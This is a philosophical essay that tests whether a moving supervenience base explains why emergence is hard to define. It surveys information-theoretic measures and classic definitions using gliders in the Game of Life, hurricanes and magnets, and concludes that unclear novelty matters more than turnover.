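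The two theories also seem to disagree about downward causation. In another example from Rosas and colleagues, the parity of the row determines bit 1 at the next step, and the other bits are random. They call this downward causation because no single bit predicts bit 1's next value. There is no downward causation on Barnett and Seth's account, because parity adds nothing to the prediction once the whole row is known. Both calculations are correct, but the theories disagree over whether to compare the whole with its parts one by one or all together, as they did with the molecules in a wheel.

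Dynamical independence lets researchers search for macro-variables without proposing one first. Milinkovic, Seth and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent multiscale organisation of neural dynamics fragments in anaesthesia*, using electrical recordings from 14 adults who received propofol, xenon or ketamine. They estimated the activity of 46 brain regions and looked for the combinations that came closest to dynamical independence.

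Under propofol and xenon, which left almost everyone with no experience to report, these combinations were more independent than in wakefulness, but also more variable. Under ketamine, which produced dreamlike experiences, they were less independent. Milinkovic and colleagues warn against equating emergence with the level of consciousness. The greater independence under propofol and xenon makes some sense, because activity can become independent of the rest of the brain when regions stop coordinating with one another. The study is small and, like earlier applications, used linear models, which would be a serious limitation for something like a storm.

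### Hoel's causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel compares whole levels of description to find the one at which causes are strongest. The original version of his method, which he published with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, uses a quantity called effective information. To calculate it, one imagines putting the system into each of its states equally often and measures how much information the chosen state provides about the next one. If effective information is higher at the macro level than at the micro level, the system shows causal emergence.

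Suppose a system has four states. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves to one of those three with equal probability, and from state 4 it always stays in state 4. Its effective information is 2 − ¾ log₂3, or about 0.81 bits. If we group the first three states as A and call the fourth B, each group always leads to itself, so the effective information is 1 bit. The macro level seems to have stronger causes, although it supervenes on the micro level.

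Grouping states only throws information away, so the gain comes from using different mixtures of states in the two calculations. Choosing equally among the four states puts the system in state 4 a quarter of the time, but choosing equally between A and B puts it there half the time. If the micro-level calculation also uses state 4 half the time, and each of the other states a sixth of the time, its result is also exactly 1 bit and the gain disappears. In general, when both calculations use the same mixture, a macro-variable can never carry more information about its future than the micro-state does.

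Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised the even mixture in 2022 as foreign to the system. Rosas and colleagues object that it may include transitions a real system never makes, and that the method requires exact knowledge of how every micro-state behaves. Hoel answers that causation concerns what would happen, not just what usually does. If every gate in a ring copies the one before it, each gate completely controls the next. But the mutual information between gates depends on how varied the starting settings are, and it is zero if they never vary. This is a good argument for considering rare states, but it does not show that all states should have equal weight at every level.

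Hoel (2025) revises the theory in *Causal Emergence 2.0* and says that it no longer needs this assumption to detect emergence. Each level's score is now its determinism plus its specificity, minus one. Determinism is 1 if every state has only one possible successor, and 0 if every state is equally likely to lead to any state. Specificity is high if different causes tend to have different effects. Causal emergence is the amount by which the score rises at higher levels.

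For the three noisy bits, effective information is 0.53 bits both for the eight rows and for the two values of parity, so there is no causal emergence under the 2013 theory. Under the new theory, the rows score 0.18 and parity scores 0.53, a gain of 0.35. The gain comes entirely from allowing for the size of each level, because 0.53 bits is a smaller share of the 3 bits that eight states could carry than of the 1 bit that two could carry. With five bits, the gain rises to 0.42, though parity behaves exactly as before. Hoel could correctly reply that an individual row now determines even less about what follows. But the measure then reflects how little the micro-description determines as much as how well the macro-variable works.

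In the revision, Hoel also divides the credit among several levels. He follows a sequence of increasingly coarse descriptions and records how much each step adds. If many steps contribute, the system has high "emergent complexity". For two similar eight-state systems, emergent complexity was 2.07 bits in the one with structure at intermediate levels and 1.67 bits in the other.

Hoel acknowledges that the result depends on the sequence chosen and that the number of possible descriptions grows very rapidly. A row of five bits has 32 states, and there are more than 10²⁶ ways to group them. Every grouping supervenes on the bits, so we still have to choose among supervening variables, and the difficulty is now the computing time needed to compare them. Hoel suggests shortcuts that avoid checking every grouping.

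### Entities that move through their material

All these methods start with a fixed list of parts, which causes problems when something moves. Once a glider has left a window of cells, its phase is no longer a function of those cells, so it fails the first condition for them. The simplest remedy is to list every cell the glider might reach. Rosas and colleagues did this with a Game of Life grid of 15 by 15 cells, on which they placed two known patterns facing each other. Their V recorded which types of pattern were present, wherever they were. They compared the starting grid with the grid 1,000 generations later and found that Ψ was 0.58.

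This shows that the types of pattern before a collision help predict the types afterwards, in a way that single cells do not. But Rosas and colleagues had to supply a catalogue of patterns, so their method did not discover any. Barnett and Seth also assume that somebody has already separated the system from its environment. Other researchers have tried to follow an entity as its parts change, or to find it in the first place.

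The cognitive scientist Randall Beer starts with a glider that is already identified. In two 2014 papers, Beer treats it as a simple case of autopoiesis, a term Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced for systems that produce their own parts and boundary. Beer uses the rules of the game to work out how the glider responds to each possible arrangement of the cells around it, and separates the arrangements that destroy it from those it survives. The result is a map of everything that can happen to a glider without destroying it.

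A single extra live cell can destroy a glider. Suppose the glider is in phase A at generation 0, in the coordinates used earlier. If there is also a live cell at (4,2), there are seven live cells after one generation, four after two, one after three and none after four. If the extra cell is at (4,4) instead, it dies immediately and the glider continues. A five-by-five square that holds the glider and a border of dead cells has 24 cells around it, with 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, possible arrangements, so a computer can check them all. This kind of analysis explains what allows a glider to persist, which supervenience does not, but it assumes that the glider has already been identified as an entity.

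Martin Biehl, working with Takashi Ikegami and Daniel Polani, tries to find entities without naming them first. In Biehl (2017), *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, the input is a set of variables, such as cells at successive times, together with the probabilities of all their possible histories. A candidate entity is a spatiotemporal pattern, meaning a choice of values for some of these variables, which may include different cells at different times. For every way of cutting the pattern into pieces, one calculates

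log₂ [probability of the whole pattern ÷ product of the probabilities of the pieces].

The pattern counts as an entity if even the smallest of these values is positive, which means that however the pattern is divided, its parts occur together more often than they would by chance.

We can test this on the three rotating bits, with all eight starting rows equally likely. Consider the pattern "bit 1 is on at step 0, bit 2 at step 1 and bit 3 at step 2". This follows a single setting as it moves, so the pattern has probability ½. If we cut it into two pieces, each piece also has probability ½, and the result is log₂(½ ÷ (½ × ½)) = 1 bit. Cutting it into three gives 2 bits, so the smallest value is 1 bit and the pattern is an entity. The pattern "bit 1 is on at steps 0, 1 and 2" instead involves three independent settings. Its probability is ⅛, which equals the product of its pieces' probabilities,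 so the result is zero. The test therefore counts the moving setting as an entity but not the fixed bit, which is what we would want for a glider.

The method lists entities without anyone having to name them beforehand, but it may list too many. In this example, the first two steps of the moving pattern also count as an entity, with the same score of 1 bit. The calculation also quickly becomes unmanageable. Three bits over three steps make nine variables, each of which can be on, off or left out of a pattern, so there are nearly 20,000 patterns. A pattern that includes all nine variables can be divided in more than 21,000 ways. Biehl therefore examines small systems. The result also depends on the probabilities assigned to the starting rows.

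An empty patch of the grid also persists, so persistence alone does not make a pattern interesting. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (Balduzzi, 2011) uses a measure that distinguishes blank patches, whose cells provide redundant information, from gliders, whose cells provide synergistic information.

In *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues ask how to recognise a biological individual without assuming that it has a cell wall or reproduces in the usual way. They take a series of measurements over time and consider different ways of dividing what was measured into a system and its environment. For each division, they calculate how much information the proposed system carries from its past into its future. The result is a set of boundaries, possibly nested, around the collections that carry information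 forward. The method finds individuals in the sense that the calculation can reject a proposed boundary.

Whether this works for something that moves depends on which boundaries one considers. In the row of rotating bits, bit 1 carries no information from one step to the next. A boundary that moves with a setting encloses something that carries one bit, but a search through fixed boundaries would miss it. *Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) addresses this problem for cellular automata. Its human author proposed tracing an entity's descendants through time, and Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions, proved the results and wrote the text. The paper replaces a window of prescribed shape with neighbourhoods that have short descriptions in the sense of algorithmic information theory. This avoids choosing a shape in advance, though it still favours simple ones.

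Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, come closest to what Abbott's examples need. A Markov blanket is a statistical boundary. Someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by learning about the outside. The algorithm takes a record of many small elements over time and assigns each element, at each moment, a probability of being internal to an object, part of its blanket or external. The labels can change, but an element cannot go directly from internal to external, and the chance of a change depends only on the state of the blanket.

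While it assigns the labels, the algorithm also fits a small number of macro-variables and the rules by which they change. Its output is a moving boundary and an approximate law for the object inside it. In a hurricane, a parcel of air could start as external, join the blanket as it approached the storm, become internal, and later leave through the blanket. The storm would keep its macro-variables throughout. This would supply the moving base that supervenience needs. It would also answer much of the worry about circularity, because nobody would have to identify the storm first.

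Beck and Ramstead tried the method on Newton's cradle, a burning fuse, a mathematical model of convection called the Lorenz attractor, and a simulated cell. The fuse is the most like a glider, since the flame moves along it while the material stays in place. The algorithm finds objects without being given a list of them, but it assumes that the world contains objects with Markov blankets and that a few variables are enough to describe each one. It relies on these assumptions to make the search manageable, because finding a Markov blanket is computationally hard even when nothing moves. All four examples are much simpler than a hurricane, whose edge is vague and whose behaviour depends on the sea beneath it.

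## Whether this explains why emergence is hard to define

Abbott gives the weakness of supervenience as one reason emergence "has been so difficult to pin down". He doesn't argue for this separately, but an argument can be constructed from what his paper says.

Most definitions of emergence include a dependence condition and an autonomy condition, and dependence is usually expressed as supervenience. A definition that uses supervenience has to specify a base. If the base is the air and water that a hurricane contains on Monday, the storm's later states do not supervene on it, so the definition excludes a standard example of emergence. If the base is all the matter the storm might ever meet, its states do supervene, but so do those of every wave and cloud in the region, and the definition hardly rules anything out. If this is right, emergence has been hard to define because the dependence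 condition was always going to be too narrow or too broad.

A base that moves with the storm avoids both problems. But people defining emergence may have overlooked it, in which case Abbott could still be right about why they struggled. There should then be definitions that exclude hurricanes because the dependence half fails, and others that their authors weakened to include them.

### Definitions that require supervenience

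The philosopher James van Cleve proposed in 1990 that a property of a whole is emergent if it supervenes on the properties of the parts with nomological but not logical necessity. Chalmers's account of strong emergence is similar. *Quantum Processes under Epistemic Constraints* (2026) quotes his requirement that high-level truths are "not conceptually or metaphysically necessitated by low-level truths". In weak emergence, by contrast, a computer with complete information about the parts and their laws could in principle predict the emergent properties. Chalmers thinks consciousness is strongly emergent. A hurricane's wind speed is not strongly emergent, because it follows logically from the motion of the air.

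A glider's phase also follows logically from its cells, but its travel is a harder case because it also depends on the rules of the Game of Life. Taken literally, van Cleve's definition makes the travel emergent, along with a dropped stone's tendency to fall. Brian McLaughlin avoided this problem in 1997 by adding that at least one of the principles connecting an emergent property with its base must be a fundamental law. The rules of the game are fundamental, but they connect cells with cells, not with gliders, so a glider's travel is not emergent under McLaughlin's definition.

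Kim combines supervenience with a different second condition, that the property has no functional reduction. A functional reduction defines a property by its causes and effects, then identifies the state that has them. Suppose we define pain as the state that is caused by tissue damage and causes wincing and avoidance. If neuroscientists find the neural state that fits this definition in human beings, they can deduce that a person in that state is in pain. They need no separate law connecting neurons with pain, because the definition already makes the connection. Kim doubts that anyone can define pain in this way, since the definition seems to leave out how pain feels.

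Meteorologists already define a hurricane this way, by its circulation and winds. Once they know how the air is moving, they need no further law about how air gives rise to hurricanes. One can similarly define a glider by how it travels, and the rules imply that certain arrangements of five cells travel that way. Hurricanes and gliders are therefore not emergent by Kim's definition.

These definitions exclude Abbott's examples, as we would expect from his explanation, but for a different reason. They exclude a hurricane because its properties follow too easily from those of the air, and they would still exclude it if it always kept the same air.

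### Whether the strength of necessity can mark off emergence

Jessica Wilson has argued that van Cleve and Chalmers characterize emergence incorrectly. Some philosophers think properties have their powers essentially, so that nothing could be an electric charge unless it repelled charges of the same sign. If they are right, the laws about charge hold in every possible world that contains charge, and whatever supervenes on charge by law also supervenes on it with metaphysical necessity.

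Suppose that certain brain states produce a fundamentally new mental force, and that producing it is essential to those states. The force then supervenes on them with metaphysical necessity, so by the modal criterion it is not strongly emergent. But it is just as new as it would be if the connection were contingent, and physicists would still have to add it to their list of forces.

The criterion can also go wrong in the other direction. A spring mousetrap would catch nothing if the laws of nature did not allow elasticity, so its ability to catch mice supervenes on its parts only given the laws. Nobody thinks that a mousetrap has a new fundamental power. One could reply by including the laws in the base, so that the ability follows logically. But a law connecting brain states with the new mental force would also be a law of nature, and including it would make the force follow logically too.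 One therefore has to decide which laws belong to the lower level, which already requires a view about which powers are fundamental.

Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, summarises a book that defines emergence by powers instead. Its two schemas concern a higher-level feature S and a lower-level feature P on a particular occasion:

- S is weakly emergent from P if S depends on P at that time and has some, but not all, of P's powers.
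- S is strongly emergent from P if S depends on P at that time and has at least one power that P lacks.

Wilson argues that these are the only two forms of emergence, and that there is a strongly emergent kind of free will. The dependence includes at least supervenience by natural law, but its strength no longer distinguishes the two forms.

A hurricane is plausibly weakly emergent. Suppose that S is the property of having winds of 150 kilometres an hour and P is the exact motion of all the air. Both have the power to knock down a certain tree, but P also has the power to put a certain molecule on a certain leaf. S lacks that power because other motions of the air would have given the same wind speed. The replacement of the storm's air over time causes no difficulty, because the storm depends at each moment on the air it contains then. But applying the schemas does require some way to tell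 whether the wind's power to knock down the tree is the same power as the air's or just a similar one, and philosophers can disagree about that even when no matter is moving.

### Definitions that reject supervenience

Paul Humphreys gave a 1997 article the title "Emergence, Not Supervenience". In his view, supervenience is mainly a requirement to apply concepts consistently, for instance to call a perfect forgery beautiful if one calls the original beautiful. He added that if one thing necessitates another, an inventory of the world can leave out the second, which is hardly what a believer in emergence wants. Humphreys listed six features of emergent properties instead, and did not require all of them in every case:

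- Nothing had the property before.
- It differs in kind from the properties it comes from.
- Nothing at the lower level could have it.
- It obeys different laws.
- It results from an essential interaction between lower-level properties.
- It belongs to the system as a whole.

A glider fits this list fairly well, since it travels although no cell does, and it has its own rule of motion. But in "How Properties Emerge", from the same year, Humphreys described a much stricter form of emergence, called fusion. Suppose x has property P and y has property Q. They interact, and afterwards x and y together have a fused property, written [P \* Q]. P and Q no longer exist as separate properties, so the fused property has no base at that time on which to supervene. This also answers Kim's exclusion argument, because no base remains that could replace the fused property as a cause. However, each of a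 glider's cells is still on or off, and each parcel of air in a hurricane still has its own velocity, so neither the glider nor the hurricane is a case of fusion.

Humphreys's best example of fusion is quantum entanglement, which Michael Silberstein and John McGeever also used in 1999 to argue that emergence involves a failure of supervenience. A physicist who measures an electron's spin along any direction will find it either "up" or "down". In one joint state of a pair of electrons, the two results are always opposite if the physicist measures both spins along the same direction. In another, they are opposite along the vertical but identical along any horizontal direction. Yet in both joint states, each electron considered separately has an even chance of either result in every direction. The separate states are therefore the same in both cases, although the pairs behave differently. Butterfield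 accepts this as emergence without supervenience, provided that the base contains only the separate states.

Timothy O'Connor and Hong Yu Wong rejected supervenience in 2005 because they think that a base causes what emerges from it, and that this takes time. Two brains could match in every physical respect at noon, even though one has just reached the arrangement that produces an emergent mental state and the other reached it a second earlier. The brain that reached it earlier may already have the mental state, while the other is only about to acquire it. O'Connor and Wong also think that such a state has fundamentally new causal powers, which physicists don't attribute to hurricanes.

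None of these arguments depends on matter passing through a system. Campbell and Bickhard come closer to Abbott. They reject the ordinary kind of supervenience base because a flame depends on its surroundings. Abbott's explanation is therefore right about a few authors, but fusion, entanglement and causation over time would all have been reasons to abandon supervenience even if there were no storms or other systems that matter passes through.

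### Definitions that leave it out

Bedau calls a large-scale property weakly emergent if one can derive it from the complete small-scale facts, but only by simulating the system's interactions step by step. His example is the R-pentomino, a group of five live cells in the Game of Life that grows wildly and throws off gliders. After 1,103 generations it settles into patterns that stand still or repeat. Nobody knows how to find that number without running the game.

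Whether a property is weakly emergent depends on which derivations exist, so discovering a short cut would show that the property had never been weakly emergent. This keeps human ignorance out of the definition but makes it hard to apply, because it is difficult to prove that no short cut exists. Oddly, the definition also excludes the position of an undisturbed glider, since a simple formula gives that position at any generation. Bedau does count being a glider gun, a pattern that produces gliders at regular intervals, as weakly emergent, although the gun in his example repeats every 46 generations and is almost as easy to predict. He allows for degrees of weak emergence, which softens the problem.

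A hurricane fits the definition better, because forecasters have to simulate it. Bedau also accounts for the turnover of matter by including whatever enters or leaves an open system among its small-scale facts. So in 2003, three years before Abbott's paper, a leading definition already had a base whose members could change.

Butterfield defines emergence as novel and robust behaviour, which is also independent of supervenience. He calls behaviour robust if it stays the same under various choices of, or assumptions about, the comparison class. A glider in the Game of Life is novel compared with single cells, and it works equally well anywhere on the grid. But in a version of the game that Bedau calls 3-3 Life, where a live cell needs exactly three live neighbours to survive, the same five cells are all dead after five generations. Whether the glider is robust therefore depends on whether one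 may change the rules, and Butterfield admits that his definition leaves room for such judgements.

Abbott defines a phenomenon as emergent over a model, such as the cells and rules of the Game of Life, if people can understand it in its own terms and it can be implemented using the elements of the model. His main examples are the glider and the Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can.

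Gliders can serve as the signals in a Turing machine built in the Game of Life. A gun can fire a steady stream of gliders across the path of a second stream, in which a glider stands for 1 and a gap for 0. The gun's gliders pass through the gaps, but when one meets a glider in the second stream, both vanish. The output is therefore the signal with its 1s and 0s swapped, which is one of the basic operations of a computer. Paul Rendell combined many such devices into a working Turing machine.

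The rules determine every cell in such a machine, but they include no concept of computation, and the theory of Turing machines would be the same if nobody had invented the Game of Life. Facts about the machine also imply facts about the cells. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the computation will ever stop. The Game of Life can run any Turing machine, so if the builder arranges for the grid to settle down when the machine stops, no program can determine for every starting grid whether the game will ever settle down. Abbott calls this kind of inference "downward entailment". Proving the result directly from the rules for cells would be much harder.

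This is a good account of why some higher-level descriptions are worth having, but the definition is very broad. Abbott says it covers anything one can compute from a state of the model or a sequence of states. It therefore includes the mass and centre of gravity of a heap of stones, and even the junk property of the five bits. He concedes that this may seem too broad. He also notes that Bedau excludes properties like mass, which the parts already have, and that Shalizi requires an emergent phenomenon to be simpler to compute with.

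Anything one can compute from a sequence of states is a function of those states, so it supervenes on them. For all these phenomena, Abbott's definition therefore already includes the very wide supervenience that he considered useless for gliders. The definition is too broad because it requires so little autonomy, not because it allows this kind of supervenience. A smaller base would not exclude the junk property.

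The table applies each definition to the two examples. "Glider" here means its path and behaviour when undisturbed.

| Definition | Supervenience | Glider emergent? | Hurricane emergent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Cleve, with McLaughlin's addition | Required | No | No |
| Kim | Required | No | No |
| Humphreys (fusion) | Rejected | No | No |
| O'Connor and Wong | Rejected | No | No |
| Silberstein and McGeever | Rejected | No | No |
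| Wilson (weak) | Required as a minimum | Yes | Yes |
| Bedau | Left out | Probably not | Probably |
| Butterfield | Left out | Depends on the comparison | Yes |
| Abbott | Left out | Yes | Yes |

Whether authors count the hurricane as emergent depends on how much novelty or autonomy they require. If the dependence half of the definition caused the difficulty, we would expect those who reject supervenience to find it easier to include the hurricane, but the three who reject it agree with Kim and van Cleve that the hurricane is not emergent. Wilson keeps a minimum of supervenience and includes it.

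### Magnets and other things that keep their parts

If turnover were the main obstacle, emergence should be easier to define in systems whose parts stay where they are. A magnet is a good test, and it is one of the core examples in Bedau and Humphreys's (2008) introduction to their anthology *Emergence*. Iron abruptly loses its magnetism when heated to about 770°C. Below that temperature, large numbers of its atoms' magnetic moments line up. Above it, the moments point in all directions and cancel out, but the atoms stay in the same piece of metal.

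Philosophers disagree about whether a magnet's behaviour can be reduced to that of its atoms. The laws governing the atoms may favour no direction, yet the cooled magnet points in a particular one. Humphreys takes this as a sign that the whole obeys different laws from its parts. Tarun Menon and Craig Callender argued in 2013 that such phase transitions may require new concepts but can still be reduced.

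Part of the dispute concerns infinity. In simple models of a magnet, physicists calculate its properties from a sum with one smoothly varying term for each arrangement of the atoms. With finitely many atoms, the sum is also smooth, so a perfectly sharp transition appears only in the limit of infinitely many atoms. Some philosophers conclude that no theory of real, finite magnets can account for the transition, while Butterfield thinks that taking a limit can be a good reduction. Neither view depends on whether the atoms change one at a time or all at once.

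Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, uses magnetism, temperature and herd immunity to argue that emergence is a measurable physical phenomenon. Herd immunity contrasts with the magnet because people are born, move away and die. If each infected person would infect four others in a fully susceptible and evenly mixed population, an outbreak shrinks once more than three quarters of the people are immune. Epidemiologists apply this threshold to whoever lives in a town at the time. They have to update their figures as residents come and go, but the turnover causes them no conceptual trouble.

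Abbott's second example, a Turing machine on the grid, also tends to stay in one place. If its tape is finite, it can occupy a fixed region, so its state supervenes on a fixed set of cells. Abbott still gives reductionism credit because only the rules turn cells on and off, and he gives the opposing view "only partial credit" because the machine's workings are complicated but in no way mysterious. His argument is about what the rules leave unexplained and doesn't depend on how many cells are available.

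The dispute over how to define emergence continues even without turnover, which limits how much of the difficulty turnover can explain. This does not refute Abbott, because he called turnover only one of the reasons.

### Disagreement among those who drop supervenience

Critics who give up supervenience still disagree about what emergence is. Humphreys holds that lower-level properties stop existing separately when they fuse, while O'Connor and Wong hold that the lower-level parts remain and something new joins them. Abbott sets aside strong emergence and holds that all interactions between higher-level things reduce to the fundamental forces of physics. Butterfield doesn't require emergent phenomena to have new powers and thinks that many of them have also been reduced.

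A recent definition from systems theory differs from all of these. *What Is a System?* (2026) describes a system by the interactions between its components, and calls properties emergent if they are not explicit in that description but become observable in the structures and behaviour derived from it. This definition does not use supervenience or add a separate level for emergent things. It would presumably include gliders, which do not appear in the rules. But "not explicit" could also apply to any arithmetical consequence of the description, such as the number of components, so the definition needs a further limit.

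Dropping supervenience seems to have widened the range of proposed definitions of emergence. If a faulty account of dependence were the main obstacle to a shared definition, the range should have narrowed. These authors dropped supervenience for different reasons, though, so perhaps nobody should have expected them to agree.

### Broad, Hempel and Oppenheim

Emergence was already contentious before philosophers had the modern notion of supervenience. In 1925 Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" with unlimited powers of calculation and complete knowledge of the structure of atoms. The archangel could work out the structure of ammonia and even the changes ammonia would cause in a human nose, but could not predict how it smells. Broad also thought that chemical properties, such as those of silver chloride, were emergent. Quantum mechanics soon began to explain chemical bonds, which removed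 much of the support for his chemical examples but did little to explain the smell of ammonia.

Broad's definition was fairly exact: emergent properties are determined by the parts but cannot be deduced from them. Kim thinks that the British emergentists still left emergence under-characterised. Stephen Pepper argued in 1926 that emergent properties must either do nothing or turn out not to be emergent, anticipating Kim's exclusion argument. Pepper's argument did not depend on the example of a storm or an organism that replaces its matter.

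In 1948, Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim tried to clarify emergence by defining it relative to a theory, a way of dividing a thing into parts and a list of attributes for describing the parts. A feature is emergent if one cannot use the theory to deduce it from those attributes. For example, it is trivial to deduce that water is a transparent liquid if the list for hydrogen includes the property of forming a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. Without that property on the list, the deduction may seem impossible. So people cannot say whether water's transparency is emergent until they have agreed on a list.

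Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that emergence reflects how much we know at a given time and is not a trait of things themselves. This definition is clear, but it gives up what Broad cared about, because a feature stops being emergent when scientists find a better theory. Their difficulty was in specifying what counts as a deduction and what premises it can use.

Abbott could correctly reply that the dependence half was present in 1925 under another name, since Broad accepted that the parts determine the whole. But Broad's condition compares any wholes that contain the same kinds of parts in the same proportions and relations, so it applies to an animal that has replaced its atoms with others of the same kind. The older disputes arose even though the dependence half worked reasonably well.

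### Unclear novelty

Dependence is easier to state than novelty. *Spacetime from Entanglement* (2026) illustrates this unusually directly, because it concerns the possible emergence of space and time, where no matter flows through anything. It requires an emergent thing to be both determined by its base and novel, and each condition rules out a trivial way of meeting the other. In the row of five bits, removing bit 3 from the base could make parity look novel, but the base would then no longer determine it. Adding parity to the base would guarantee that the base determines it, but parity would then not be novel. The paper still acknowledges that what novelty requires "is not easily formalized".

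Kim identifies a related problem with irreducibility, which only describes what a relation is not. Number theory is irreducible to the study of moving fluids, and geological properties are irreducible to economic ones, but these pairs have nothing interesting in common. So knowing that the mind is irreducible to the brain would reveal little about how they are related. Kim makes the same complaint about supervenience, because classical emergentists accept it as a fact that nobody can explain. He thinks supporters of emergence still need to explain what emergence is and how emergent properties can affect the lower level.

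Kim partly supports Abbott by agreeing that supervenience contributes little to a definition of emergence. But Kim's reason applies equally to pain and to a storm, and would apply even to a brain that never replaced an atom.

Much of the variety in definitions of emergence comes from the autonomy half, as a rough count shows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five relations that authors have used to express dependence, including composition and causation as well as supervenience. For autonomy, authors have appealed to novel powers, properties, forces, laws or effects, each of which may be fundamental or not, and also to irreducibility, non-linearity and the failure of parts to add up in a simple way. Pairing each of the five relations with each of these thirteen kinds of autonomy would give 65 definitions, though some of the combinations probably make no sense. Discarding supervenience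 would still leave 52.

### Knowledge and the world

Some authors use "emergent" for what observers cannot predict, and others for what is new in the world regardless of any observer. The two are easy to confuse because a failure of prediction is often the evidence for novelty. Broad, for example, believed emergence was an objective feature of nature, but he identified it by testing what someone could deduce.

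The vocabulary makes the confusion worse. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence* associates weak emergence with unpredictability, while the Stanford encyclopedia treats it as a claim about what exists. Two people could therefore both call a hurricane weakly emergent, one meaning that forecasters are often wrong about it and the other meaning that it is a real thing with its own patterns of behaviour.

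Abbott says that an observer's surprise has little to do with how we should understand nature. In his account, people are surprised because they often notice a phenomenon before they know what produces it. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025), by contrast, proposes a classification that depends on the observer, and notes that existing definitions often connect emergence with novelty, unpredictability and surprise. An engineer who programmed a swarm to form a circle and a visitor who sees the circle form could then classify the same behaviour differently. Such a classification may be useful in engineering, where unexpected behaviour can be a hazard, but it doesn't identify new causal powers in O'Connor and Wong's sense.

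### Several kinds of emergence

Perhaps nobody has found the right definition of emergence because the word covers several things. Erica Onnis (2023), in *Emergence: A pluralist approach*, compares particle decay, free will and the division of labour in ant colonies, and finds that the criteria drawn from them only partly overlap. A free neutron's decay produces an electron that was not one of the neutron's parts, whereas the division of labour in a colony is an arrangement of existing ants. Onnis suggests treating emergence as an open cluster of features, so that a phenomenon can count as emergent without having all of them.

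Other surveys make this look plausible. Prosser (2012), in *Emergent Causation*, finds only one clear common factor among the many properties people have called emergent. This is the broad idea that a complex enough system in the right configuration acquires properties that nobody could have predicted from the laws for simpler systems. *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025) reports no consensus on what emergence is or why it matters. It discusses thirteen characteristics, of which novelty is the main candidate for a defining one. Kim complained in 2006 that people who discuss emergence often seem to share only the word.

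Pluralism explains why authors can each have a reasonable definition and still disagree. It explains less about why particular definitions are hard to complete, since someone defining only Butterfield's sort of emergence still has to decide what counts as novel. Wilson would also object to an open-ended list of kinds of emergence, because she thinks every genuine case fits one of two schemas. The unclear standard of novelty therefore seems to be the more basic difficulty, and it is unclear in large part because claims about knowledge are mixed with claims about the world.

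Turnover explains much less of the difficulty. If every definition in the table used a base that moves with the hurricane, the answers in the last column would stay the same. Kim would still say that meteorologists can reduce the storm to moving air, and Abbott would still say that they can understand it in its own terms.
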